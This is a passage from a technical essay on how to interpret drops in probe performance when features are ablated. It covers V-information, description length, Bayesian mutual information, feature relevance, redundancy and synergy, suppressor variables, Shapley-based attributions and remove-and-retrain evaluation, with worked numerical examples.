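In the XOR example, the drop is 0 bits for constant predictions, 1 bit for linear probes and 0 bits for MLPs. Enlarging the family never raises V-entropy, but it can lower the two V-entropies in a drop by different amounts, so the drop may grow or shrink. The drop also depends on how B is encoded. Replacing (b₁, b₂) with (b₁, b₁ XOR b₂) loses no information, and a linear probe on the new B can make the prediction without A.

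On this account, a claim that A adds information about Y is incomplete unless it names the probe family. For example, removing A might reduce the information about Y that linear probes can extract by 1 bit, but not reduce what two-unit MLPs can extract. Together, these results suggest that A contains the result of a computation whose inputs are in B. If the drop persisted with increasingly expressive probe families, and there were enough data to train them well, it would be more plausible that B lacks the information altogether.

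Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of family open, treating it as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, to be made for reasons outside the theory. Pimentel and Cotterell object that restricting the analysis to linearly encoded information "seems arbitrary". The objection is strongest when a researcher wants to know what a representation contains in general, and weaker when someone plans to build a linear classifier on it, because the family then describes what that person will be able to extract.

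Expressive families also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that if all the log probabilities lie between −K and K, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ an estimate from N examples misses the true V-information by at most

4R + 2K √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well it can fit random noise. The guarantee is very loose. Suppose no predicted probability is below 1 in 128, so K is 7 bits. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.38 bits, almost ten times the larger of the two gaps between ELMo's layers on parts of speech. Reducing that term to 0.04 bits would take about 900,000 examples. The bound covers the worst case, so real errors are probably much smaller, but it can't be used to confirm differences of this size.

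### V-information in recent work

Andrews and Mengaldo (2026), in *When Does Text Inform?*, tested V-information on data whose content they controlled. They generated a sine wave that sometimes drops without warning to a flat line, and paired it with short texts about what comes next. They measured how much R² rises when a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, receives the text as well as the signal's past values. This is an input ablation with the text as A.

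V-information and the five other measures tested all ranked correct texts as the most informative. V-information also ranked incorrect texts above irrelevant ones. About 70% of the incorrect texts stated the opposite of what would happen, so a regression could improve its forecasts by reversing those statements. A drop therefore shows that A is predictive, but false statements can be predictive too.

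The ceiling that Garg recommends for interpreting drops also depends on the family of predictors. In the network for combining scientific studies, the 95% recovered was a share of the improvement available to linear predictors on the full input. The share was 78% when measured against the exact limit for an unrestricted predictor, with probes on the representation alone.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that V-information describes the best predictor in a family, which may be far better than the system in use. In its example, two systems have the same one bit of V-information, but one never misclassifies and the other is wrong half the time.

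### Measuring effort by description length

V-information treats every member of a family as equally easy to find. An MLP gets no V-information from A in the XOR example, although learning the XOR from b₁ and b₂ takes more work than copying A. Voita and Titov's code lengths include this work. Their variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges more for weights that need high precision. Their online code never sends the weights. Alice has the vectors and the tags, Bob has only the vectors, and they proceed as follows:

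1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags with a code that treats all tags as equally likely. With 950,028 words and 45 tags, this is about 950 tags at 5.49 bits each, or 5,200 bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the tags sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next portion, at a cost of −log₂ q(y) bits per tag.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with portions that roughly double in size until Bob has every tag.

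The total code length is low if the probe needs few examples to learn the task. For real tags, the online code takes 96,000 bits with ELMo's first layer and 115,000 with its second, 11,000 and 12,000 more than the variational code. The totals were stable across ten probe settings.

The relevant measure for an ablation is how many bits A saves. In the XOR example, suppose a learner keeps a tally for each case and gives a label the probability (times the label was seen in this case + 1) / (examples seen of this case + 2). If the learner tallies the four combinations of b₁ and b₂, it needs 4 log₂ 251 ≈ 32 bits to send 1,000 labels spread evenly across them. It needs only 2 log₂ 501 ≈ 18 bits if it tallies the two values of A instead. A therefore saves 14 bits, even though a complete table of the four combinations also predicts Y perfectly.

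Pimentel and Cotterell object that description length grows without limit as the dataset grows. In this example, the saving rises to about 34 bits for a million labels, while the saving per label falls almost to zero. A description length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset. Hewitt and colleagues add that a researcher still has to choose a probe family and, similarly, how to penalize complexity. They regard the approach as complementary to theirs and note that conditional probing could use description length as its score.

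Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, question whether such probes are necessary. People developed these probes partly because ordinary probes often score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed test items that a probe could answer by remembering labels from the training data. An MLP probe for Penn Treebank tags then scored 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on a copy with random weights. Their reported percentage drops imply scores of about 97% and 83% before filtering, so the gap grew from roughly 14 points to 35. This supports using better test sets, but it doesn't measure how much work A saves. They also caution against reading their paper as a general criticism of description-length probes.

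They also argue that with a large dataset of n examples, describing a simple probe with p weights takes about (p/2) log₂ n bits whatever the representation, so this number can't help compare representations. The approximation doesn't seem to apply at this scale. For a linear probe with 46,000 weights and 950,028 words, it gives about 457,000 bits, nearly five times the length of the entire online code that Voita and Titov measured with a much larger probe.

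### Measuring information at a given amount of data

Pimentel and Cotterell give the name Bayesian mutual information to their measure of what a learner gains from a representation after a given amount of training data:

I_θ(A→Y | d_N) = H_θ(Y | d_N) − H_θ(Y | A, d_N)

where d_N is a set of N training examples. Each term is the expected cross-entropy, on new data, of an agent that started with a prior over possible models and updated it on d_N. Their objection to V-information is that it has no place for N. They want to define ease of extraction by how much a learner needs to know about the task, and not by the complexity of the probe.

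For the tallying learner, the effect of ablating A depends on the number of training examples. Before training, the learner gives even odds with or without A, so A adds nothing. After eight evenly spread examples, its cross-entropy is 0.42 bits when it tallies b₁ and b₂ and 0.26 when it tallies A, so A adds 0.15 bits. After 1,000 examples, A adds only 0.003 bits. A drop measured at one training size would miss this rise and fall, so it is natural to report the result as a learning curve.

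Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under certain conditions, the measure approaches V-information as N grows, or mutual information if the true probabilities are among the models that the agent considers. The choice of family is therefore still necessary, because it determines this limit. At smaller N, the measure can be negative because the agent has to learn from the data that A should be ignored.

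The result also depends on the prior. A learner that kept a separate tally for every combination of A, b₁ and b₂ would see the same four cases with A as without it, so A would not help it at any N. Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for real probes, so Pimentel and Cotterell approximate it by training an MLP to find the single most probable set of weights. A full Bayesian agent would average over many sets of weights, which would make its predictions more cautious. Some of the negative information they measured for BERT on very small samples may therefore come from this approximation.

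## What it means for a removed feature to be relevant

If both probes are perfect, so that training errors, restricted probe families and small samples don't matter, the drop in cross-entropy is exactly I(Y;A|B). A positive drop then proves that A adds information about Y to B, and a drop of zero proves that it adds none. Neither result settles whether A is relevant to Y in the everyday sense, because A can be associated with Y without adding information to B, or add information without being associated with Y on its own.

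### Strong and weak relevance

Machine learning researchers faced this problem when choosing which features to give a classifier. *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) applies four earlier definitions of relevance to one simple example, finds that all of them give unexpected answers, and proposes two degrees of relevance instead. Both concern an optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label according to the true probabilities.

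- A feature is strongly relevant if the optimal classifier gets worse when it loses that feature alone.
- A feature is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but would improve the optimal classifier on some subset of the other features.
- Any other feature is irrelevant.

A is strongly relevant if p(y|a,b) differs from p(y|b) for some values that can occur together, where B is all the other features. This is equivalent to I(Y;A|B) > 0. Ablating one source at a time therefore detects strong relevance but can't detect weak relevance, however good the probes are.

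Removing a strongly relevant feature may not lower accuracy. Suppose A is the only feature, and its values 0 and 1 are equally common. A word is a noun 90% of the time when A is 1 and 60% of the time when A is 0. The optimal classifier always predicts a noun, so it is right 75% of the time with or without A. But its cross-entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.81 bits when A is removed.

In Kohavi and John's example, X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent fair bits, X₄ is the opposite of X₂, X₅ is the opposite of X₃, and Y is X₁ XOR X₂. The table gives the information in bits.

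| Feature | Information about Y by itself | Drop when removed alone | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | strong |
| X₂ and X₄ | 0 | 0 | weak |
| X₃ and X₅ | 0 | 0 | none |

Removing either X₂ or X₄ loses no information about Y, because each can replace the other, but removing both loses the whole bit. None of the five features predicts Y by itself, so a researcher who tested each one alone would find nothing. One-at-a-time ablation finds X₁ but can't distinguish X₂, which together with X₁ determines Y, from X₃, which is unrelated to Y.

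Kohavi and John point out that ordinary ways of encoding data have a similar effect. A common encoding represents a colour with four possible values as four indicator bits, exactly one of which is 1. Any three of the bits determine the fourth, so no single bit is strongly relevant even if the colour determines Y. Similarly, a researcher who ablates a representation one neuron at a time could find that no single neuron is strongly relevant, even if the neurons together determine Y.

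When a classifier is limited, removing a relevant feature may not lower its performance, and removing an irrelevant one may. Let Y be (X₁ AND X₂) OR X₃, with three independent fair bits. All three are strongly relevant, but a classifier that can only test a single conjunction does best with X₃ alone, at 87.5%, and is just as accurate without X₁. A feature that always equals 1 contains no information, but removing it can lower the performance of a linear classifier whose threshold is fixed at zero, which may rely on the feature to shift its decision boundary. Neither problem occurs with a perfect classifier.

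### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, object that a fall in accuracy can't distinguish a source that is informative by itself from one that helps only in combination with another. They use partial information decomposition, which they credit to Williams and Beer (2010). It divides everything that A and B together reveal about Y into four parts:

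- redundant information, R, which either source provides
- information unique to A, written U_A
- information unique to B, written U_B
- synergistic information, S, which only the two sources together provide

The information in A by itself and the drop from removing A each contain two of these parts:

I(Y;A) = U_A + R

I(Y;A|B) = U_A + S

The drop therefore leaves out the redundant information in A and includes synergistic information that A does not contain by itself. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives S − R, so there must be synergy if the drop is larger than I(Y;A) and redundancy if it is smaller.

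Probes can estimate I(Y;A), I(Y;B) and I(Y;A,B), but these three values can't determine four unknown parts, so the decomposition needs another definition. Amit and colleagues consider every joint distribution that preserves how A relates to Y and how B relates to Y, even if it changes how A and B occur together. They define U_A as the smallest value of I(Y;A|B) across these distributions. The other three parts then follow from the equations.

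Removing A loses 0.5 bits in two versions of the corpus of "love" and "music", but the kind of information lost differs. B is the word in both. In the original version, A is the context feature. Of its 0.81 bits, 0.31 are redundant with the word and 0.5 are unique, and there is no synergy. In the new version, A records only whether the sentence is a question. Half of the occurrences of each word are in questions, "love" is a verb in questions and a noun elsewhere, and "music" is always a noun. A then has no unique information, and all 0.5 bits lost are synergy.

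This is because A and B now have the same statistical relation to the tag, which is a verb only if A and B both take one particular value. We can therefore construct a distribution that preserves both relations and in which A and B always match, so A adds nothing to B there. (Amit and colleagues say the logical AND of two bits, which has this structure, contains some unique information, but under their own definition it contains none.) A's 0.31 bits count as redundant even though A and the word are independent in this corpus, so information can be redundant without being copied.

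### Copies, synergy and noise cancelling

In the following three cases, Y is a fair bit and the probes are perfect. In the first, A and B are both copies of Y. In the second, A and B are independent fair bits and Y is A XOR B. In the third, B is a copy of Y with random errors, and A is 1 when B is wrong and 0 otherwise. In symbols, A = N and B = Y XOR N, where N is independent of Y and equals 1 with probability 0.1.

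| Case | I(Y;A) in bits | I(Y;A\|B) in bits | Accuracy on A and B (%) | Accuracy on B alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Synergy | 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Noise cancelling | 0 | 0.47 | 100 | 90 |

Removing A has no effect when another feature is a copy of it, even though A contains all the available information about Y. In the XOR case, A doesn't help predict Y by itself, but Y can't be predicted without it.

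In the noise-cancelling case, someone who has only B should trust it and will be right 90% of the time, which leaves −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Y. Adding the log, A, removes all of that uncertainty because it records which values to flip. But A alone doesn't help predict Y, since the typist makes mistakes equally often on 0s and 1s. A is therefore a suppressor variable, a feature that is independent of Y but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Checking whether A correlates with B would not reveal this either, because B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the typist made a mistake.

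Noise cancelling and the XOR are the same case with different amounts of noise, since Y equals A XOR B in both. If the typist gets 30% wrong, removing the log loses 0.88 bits of information about Y. At 50%, removing it loses the full bit, and neither the copy nor the log is informative alone. No natural point on this scale separates a suppressor from one half of a joint signal.

The earlier tagging example works the same way. The usual tag corresponds to the typist's copy, and A, which records only whether a word has its usual tag, corresponds to the log.

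### The objection from suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that importance scores mislead people if they can be high for features that have no connection to the target, Y. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with Y, meaning that the feature and Y are not independent.

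Haufe and colleagues' simplest counterexample is X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y. The best linear model outputs X₁ + X₂, which is exactly Y. It gives both features a weight of 1, although X₂ on its own contains no information about Y. The output is also independent of X₂, because the model uses X₂ only to remove its influence from X₁. They say that such examples call into question what it means for a model to use a feature.

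They also describe a medical version. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A model would then need a patient's age to interpret a reading, and someone who saw that age was important to the model might wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often.

According to Haufe and colleagues, most popular ways of scoring features lack the property, including gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots, counterfactual explanations and permutation importance. They add that the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines the quantity being divided among the features. They criticise ablation for the same reason. Removing X₂ inevitably makes the model perform worse, so using ablation to check importance scores would confirm a high score for X₂.

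*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the size of the effect in a less extreme example. Y is −1 or 1, X₁ is Y plus noise with variance s₁², and X₂ is only noise, which has correlation c with the noise in X₁. In a fixed linear model, setting the weight of X₂ to zero raises the squared error by α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of X₁. This increase is positive whenever the two noises are correlated. Shuffling the values of X₂ instead raises the error by twice as much, because the shuffled values add new noise and also fail to cancel the noise in X₁.

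Retraining doesn't remove the problem. If s₁² and c are both 0.8, the best possible classifier is right 96.9% of the time with both features and 86.8% of the time with X₁ alone. Accuracy would therefore fall by about 10 points in a perfectly executed ablation, even though the removed feature is pure noise.

An obvious reply is that adding to a prediction is itself a form of relevance. By Kohavi and John's definition, X₂ is strongly relevant in both examples because the optimal classifier gets worse without it. They considered defining relevance as association with the label but objected that this fails for parity problems such as the XOR. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, agree that testing features one by one is not enough, because interactions between features can create information that no single feature has. (Their example is the product of two bits that are each 0 or 1, but either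 bit alone contains 0.31 bits about the product. The example works if the bits are −1 and 1, since the product is then an XOR.)

In one-time pad encryption, the sender XORs a message with a random key of the same length. Neither the key nor the encrypted text alone reveals anything about the message. It therefore seems reasonable to call the key relevant to reading the message while denying that it contains the message.

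Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish two meanings of importance: a feature's influence on a model's decisions and its statistical relation to the target. They require the second before calling a feature important, because readers tend to interpret an important brain region, for example, as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. The objection holds against reading a drop as evidence of association, but not against the claim of addition, which is true in the examples above.

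If removing a layer lowers a probe's tagging accuracy, that layer may contain information about parts of speech, or it may contain something like sentence length that helps the probe correct for variation in the other layers. I would guess that pure suppressors, which help only in the second way, are rare among whole layers, since a layer's vector contains so much information, and more common among single neurons.

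### A small drop from each of three token positions

The opposite result, in which no removal matters much, can be hard to interpret, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) shows. Jia and Mu insert a wrong step into a language model's written reasoning and make the model continue from there. They sort the continuations by whether the model ignores the error, corrects it openly or follows it to a wrong answer. Probes then predict the type of continuation from the model's internal states at three positions, which are before, at and after the inserted error. Each position supplies 3,584 numbers per layer, and Jia and Mu compress the combined 10,752 to 128 before training the probes.

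They then removed each position in turn and retrained the probes. Removing the position after the error from a linear probe for the three types caused the largest drop, 1.8 points. Most removals caused drops of less than one point. Jia and Mu conclude that the signal is "distributed across the perturbation neighborhood".

"Distributed" could mean that each position contains a different piece of the signal or that each contains most of it (unique or redundant information, in the decomposition's terms). If the pieces were separate, we would expect larger drops. Probes that predict whether the model ignores the error score about 80%, while always giving the more common answer would score 67% in the default sample. If each position supplied a third of that 13-point advantage, removing one would lower accuracy by about 4 points. Redundancy is therefore more likely, and Jia and Mu mention substantial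 redundancy across positions when they justify the compression.

The drop of 1.8 points is harder to interpret. The linear probe for three types scores about 7 points less than the MLP, whose best result is 75.3%, so it does only slightly better than constant guessing and has little room to drop. Jia and Mu weight the rare types more heavily in training, which lowers the linear probe's accuracy, so the probe may detect more than its score suggests. Removing a position may also let the 128 compressed numbers describe the other two positions in more detail, which would offset part of the loss.

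The order of the positions also matters. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the model's state after the error should identify all of the text up to that point, and so determine the states at the two earlier positions. Removing either earlier position therefore could not make a perfect probe perform worse. Only removing the position after the error could lose mutual information. Removing it did cause the largest drop, but 1.8 points is too small to support a conclusion.

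### Testing A alone and removing groups

Training a probe on each position by itself would help distinguish redundant information from separate pieces. If each of these probes did nearly as well as one trained on all three positions, the signal would be redundant. More generally, probing A alone estimates I(Y;A), which includes redundant information and excludes synergy. The estimate for copies would correctly be one bit, while ablation gives zero.

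Haufe and colleagues favour a related method, Pattern, which measures how each feature covaries with the trained model's output. In their example with X₁ = Y − X₂, the output is Y, which doesn't covary with X₂, so X₂ scores zero. But if the output were the XOR of A and B, both inputs would also score zero, and a probe on A alone would miss the XOR too.

Reporting both I(Y;A) and the drop is much more informative than reporting only one. If I(Y;A) is high but there is no drop, A's information is redundant. If there is a drop but I(Y;A) is zero, A contributes only through synergy, which includes suppression. If both are 0.5 bits, however, A may contain 0.5 bits of unique information, or it may contain 0.5 bits of redundant information and also contribute 0.5 bits through synergy.

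Even both tests together can miss a relevant feature. In Kohavi and John's example, X₂ has no information about Y by itself because it is useful only in combination with X₁, and removing it causes no drop in performance because X₄ can replace it. To find that X₂ is relevant, a researcher has to remove X₂ and X₄ together, or remove X₄ first and then see what X₂ adds.

Removing groups of features can reveal weak relevance if researchers know which features to group. Neighbouring layers and neighbouring token positions are natural candidates because they are likely to contain the same information. A drop in performance after removing a group doesn't show which member was responsible, and a drop is less surprising when the group is larger. Testing every group soon becomes impractical because each needs its own probe. Three token positions have only 7 non-empty subsets, but 13 layers have 8,191.

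### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines all of these tests into one number for each source. Imagine adding the sources to a probe one at a time, in a random order, and recording how much the information about Y increases when A joins. The Shapley value of A is the average increase over all possible orders. With two sources, A comes first half of the time and second the other half, so

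φ(A) = ½ I(Y;A) + ½ I(Y;A|B) = U_A + ½ (R + S)

The Shapley values of all sources add up to the total information. In Kohavi and John's example, X₁ gets 2/3 of a bit, X₂ and X₄ get 1/6 each, and X₃ and X₅ get zero. Shapley values therefore distinguish weakly relevant features from irrelevant ones, which ablation does not.

But the average doesn't show how a source contributes. For two sources, the interaction measure I(Y;A,B) − I(Y;A) − I(Y;B) can show this. It equals S − R, synergy minus redundancy. The table gives the average and the interaction, in bits, for the three cases with copies, synergy and noise.

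| Case | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Synergy | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1 |
| Noise cancelling | 0.23 | 0.77 | +0.47 |

Two copies of a feature get the same Shapley values as the two halves of an XOR, although you could safely delete one of the copies but neither half of the XOR. The log of typing mistakes gets a Shapley value of 0.23 bits even though it is independent of Y. Haufe and colleagues object to this kind of result.

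*Lluna* (2026) gives an example from a model that combines vision, audio and subtitles. On one task, subtitles interact positively with both audio and vision, at about 0.029 nats (0.04 bits) each. Their average Shapley value is −0.007 nats (about −0.01 bits), which alone would make them look useless. The calculation uses one fixed model for every subset of sources, so it describes how that model uses subtitles, not what would happen if someone retrained it without them.

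Interaction estimates also need a lot of data. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses InterSHAP to measure what share of a model's behaviour comes from interactions between sources. On test sets of 686 and 138 examples, the estimates varied too much to compare methods reliably, even with 15 random seeds.

### Correcting for causal context

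Martin and Haufe want a measure that keeps genuine interactions but gives suppressors no credit. Their main example is a blood glucose test for diabetes in a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

G is the glucose reading, C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes. A reading of 135 makes diabetes about 66% likely after an average breakfast (C = 60), but less than 1% likely after a large one (C = 100), because the large breakfast explains the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, although the two are unrelated.

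The association appears only because the calculation holds G fixed. G is a collider, a variable with two causes, and learning the value of a collider makes its causes informative about each other. Martin and Haufe avoid this by replacing the observed context with an intervention:

importance of A in context B = E[Y|A, do(B)] − E[Y|do(B)]

The notation do(B) means that someone sets B from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. If a technician sets the glucose reading to 135, the reading no longer reflects diabetes or breakfast, so C gives no information about Y and its importance is zero. Nothing else in the example causes C, so setting C is equivalent to observing it, and knowing the breakfast still makes G more informative about Y. The cc-Shapley value averages these importances over all subsets with the usual Shapley weights.

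Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a value of zero whenever no open path in the causal graph connects it to Y. Their method can also correct the direction of an association. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but it counts as evidence against diabetes under ordinary Shapley values because they hold the patient's glucose and average blood sugar fixed. When the values are computed with interventions, it counts as evidence for diabetes.

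The correction changes which feature gets credit for a drop, but a probe without C would still predict diabetes less well. Martin and Haufe assign the benefit of knowing C to G, which C helps to interpret. If we apply the same idea in bits to the typist's copy and the log of mistakes, the log gets 0 and the copy gets 0.77, so 0.23 of the total bit is assigned to neither. This loses one of the main attractions of Shapley values, which is that they add up to the total.

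The correction also requires knowing the causal structure, which no ablation can reveal. In the XOR case, any two of A, B and Y are independent, and any two determine the third. If A and B cause Y, cc-Shapley gives A half a bit. If A and Y cause B, it gives A nothing. This would happen if B were a typed copy of Y and A marked the typist's errors, with half of the values wrong at random. Both causal structures produce the same data and the same one-bit drop when A is removed.

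Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the causal graph is usually unknown, that the number of subsets grows quickly, and that the method assumes each variable has a fixed meaning across the dataset. They also assume no hidden common causes. That assumption fits probing poorly, because the sentence determines A and B through the network and also determines the tag that a person assigns. Someone could add the sentence to the graph, but would still have to decide what it means to set one layer's vector while leaving the sentence unchanged. Cc-Shapley is therefore more useful here for explaining why a drop can mislead than for correcting it.

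### The dispute over vision-and-language models

Researchers who study models that take both images and text have debated similar questions, though often with a different goal. They commonly measure how much vision matters by subtracting a model's accuracy with text alone from its accuracy with both inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue that this measure misses some of what a model does with images.

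Their first argument is that comparing a model's scores with and without the image can miss its reliance on the image when it answers incorrectly. If the model misinterprets the image and gets the question wrong, it scores zero. It will probably score zero without the image too, so the difference is zero.

The second argument concerns a task in which the model decides whether a caption matches an image. Given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model answers that they don't match. If a researcher deletes the image, the model will still give that answer, so the measured importance of vision is again zero.

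An alternative method masks different combinations of words and image patches in the input to a fixed model and calculates a Shapley value for each word and patch. It then adds up the absolute values for the words and for the patches, and reports each sum as a share of the total. The calculation uses only the model's output, not the correct answer.

The first argument is right about reliance, but it isn't an objection to using ablation to measure information. If a model uses an image and gets the answer wrong, the image influenced its output, but this doesn't show that the model extracted information about the correct answer. Someone who probes a representation for Y is looking for information about the correct answer, so it is appropriate to ignore unproductive reliance.

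The second argument depends on looking only at mismatched pairs. Whether a caption matches an image is a synergistic label, like an XOR, because it may be impossible to tell from either one alone. Suppose that a test set contains equal numbers of matched and mismatched pairs, and that a model that scores 100% with the image always answers "no match" without it. Its accuracy on mismatched pairs stays the same, but it gets every matched pair wrong, so its overall accuracy falls to 50%. The average over both kinds of pairs correctly shows that the image matters.

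Parcalabescu and Frank's results for LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, show how much the measures can differ. On one benchmark, its accuracy is 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the text. Removing the text therefore lowers accuracy by 64.5 points and removing the image lowers it by 41.5, which makes the text look more important. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that this difference reveals more about the task than about the model, because the question usually indicates what type of answer to give. Their own measure attributes 51.5% of the model's behaviour on the same benchmark to the text and 48.5% to the image.

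Parcalabescu and Frank also try to settle a disagreement between two studies from 2021. Gat and colleagues found that models rely more on text, while Stella Frank and colleagues found that they rely more on vision. LXMERT was the only model both studies had tested. Parcalabescu and Frank side with Stella Frank and colleagues because, by their own measure, text accounts for only 41.9% of LXMERT's behaviour on a set of caption-matching tests. But the same measure gives 51.5% and 57.8% for text on two question-answering benchmarks, so the model's reliance on text seems to depend on the task. This would explain some of the disagreement without either study being wrong.

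Amit and colleagues criticise MM-SHAP for reporting only overall proportions, which discards the interactions between image and text. Their alternative scores each source by its share of the unique information, which for source A is U_A / (U_A + U_B). This also discards interactions, and it is undefined for copies and for the XOR, because neither source has unique information in those cases.

The same problem affects one of their tests, in which Y is the sum of two independent variables with the same distribution. Their method gives each variable a share of about 50%, which they take as confirmation. But by their definition, two sources with the same relation to Y have no unique information, so each exact share is zero divided by zero. The 50% probably comes from small errors introduced by grouping continuous values into clusters.

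When applied to real models, the method uses the model's output as Y, not the correct answer, so like MM-SHAP it measures what the output depends on. A high score for images would not show that the images helped the model answer correctly.

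## How features are removed and when a measured drop is real

MM-SHAP hides words and image patches from a trained model, while an input ablation trains a new probe without the features being tested. Both remove features, but they can give very different results on the same data.

Suppose A and B are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and Y is their sum. Y is a number here instead of a tag because this makes the errors easy to calculate. A linear probe learns to output A + B, which is always right. The table gives the average squared error, assuming ample training data, after a researcher removes A in each of five ways. For comparison, Y has a variance of 3.8.

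| Method | Error | What it measures | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A and retrain | 0.19 | What A adds to B | The probe has fewer weights and may need other training settings |
| Replace A with noise of equal dimension and retrain | 0.19 | What A adds beyond equally many useless numbers | The probe may overfit the noise |
| Fill A with its mean, keep the probe | 1 | How much this probe relies on A | The probe receives unfamiliar combinations of A and B |
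| Shuffle A across examples, keep the probe | 2 | Reliance on A, plus the harm from wrong values | The probe receives unfamiliar combinations of A and B |
| Draw a new A that fits B, keep the probe | 0.38 | Reliance on the part of A that B can't predict | Someone has to model A given B |

After retraining without A, the probe predicts Y = A + B as 1.9B, because 0.9B is the best guess of A. Its error is the part of A that B can't predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The fixed probe outputs B when A is set to 0, so its error is all of A, which has a variance of 1. Shuffling replaces A with its value from another example, so the error is the difference between two unrelated values of A, which has a variance of 2. Removing A therefore produces an error variance equal to 5% of the variance of Y with retraining and 53% with shuffling, although every probe was optimal for the features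 it was trained on.

Retraining the probe without A measures how well the remaining features can predict Y, which is a property of the data, while keeping the original probe measures how much that probe relies on A. If A and B are both copies of Y, a probe that outputs A and a probe that outputs B both predict Y perfectly. Replacing A with its mean stops the first probe from predicting Y but doesn't affect the second, even though both use the same data and B still fully determines Y.

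### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much retraining matters when testing methods that score each pixel's importance to an image classifier. Their benchmark, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new classifier from scratch on the altered images. They tested 18 scoring methods on three datasets, with five training runs for each method and share of pixels replaced.

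As a control, they also chose pixels at random. On ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs, their classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. So at least 63 of the 76 points that the fixed classifier lost were due to unfamiliar images rather than missing information. The true figure may be higher, because they used the same training settings for every altered version of a dataset.

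Without retraining, three widely used scoring methods looked good because removing the pixels they selected made the classifier much worse. After retraining, removing those pixels did no more damage than removing random ones.

Hooker and colleagues also tried both procedures on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining it held until they began removing the four informative features. The other 12 share noise with those four, so they are probably suppressors, which Haufe and colleagues warn about. The original model can use the suppressors to cancel the noise, and a retrained model can cancel it by comparing the four informative features with each other.

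Hooker and colleagues say that if accuracy drops after removing pixels and retraining (ROAR), the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier. Later work gives reasons to doubt this inference. *GANMEX* (2020) says ROAR indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map of pixel scores can get a better ROAR result after a change that destroys all its information about the model.

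In their experiments, blurring the maps lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring doesn't use the model. With blurred maps, the removed pixels tend to form compact patches, whose content is harder to infer from the remaining pixels. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0% when half of the image was removed as scattered random pixels and 28.2% when half was removed as a single random rectangle. ROAR therefore measures what remains in the images, which is a weakness in a test of explanations but is what an input ablation should measure.

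If researchers remove different features from different examples, a retrained model can learn from the pattern of gaps. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier only on masks, which record the positions of the removed pixels but none of the image. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% using full images. The same problem can arise when researchers remove the highest-scoring neurons separately for each word, but not when they remove a whole layer from every word, because the gap is then always in the same place.

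Rong and colleagues filled in each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which made the gaps hard to see. They ranked eight scoring methods with and without retraining. When they used one fixed colour for all gaps, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.15 if they removed the most important pixels first and 0.09 if they removed the least important first. When they filled the gaps with weighted averages, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.94. They concluded that retraining is unnecessary and that skipping it saves about 99% of the computing time.

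Their conclusion concerns the order of the methods, and the sizes of the drops could still differ. It also depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, and there is no equally simple rule for filling in a missing layer. Another way to avoid repeated retraining is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains a language model on partly masked text and checks that each masked test input resembles the training data.

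### Shuffling correlated features

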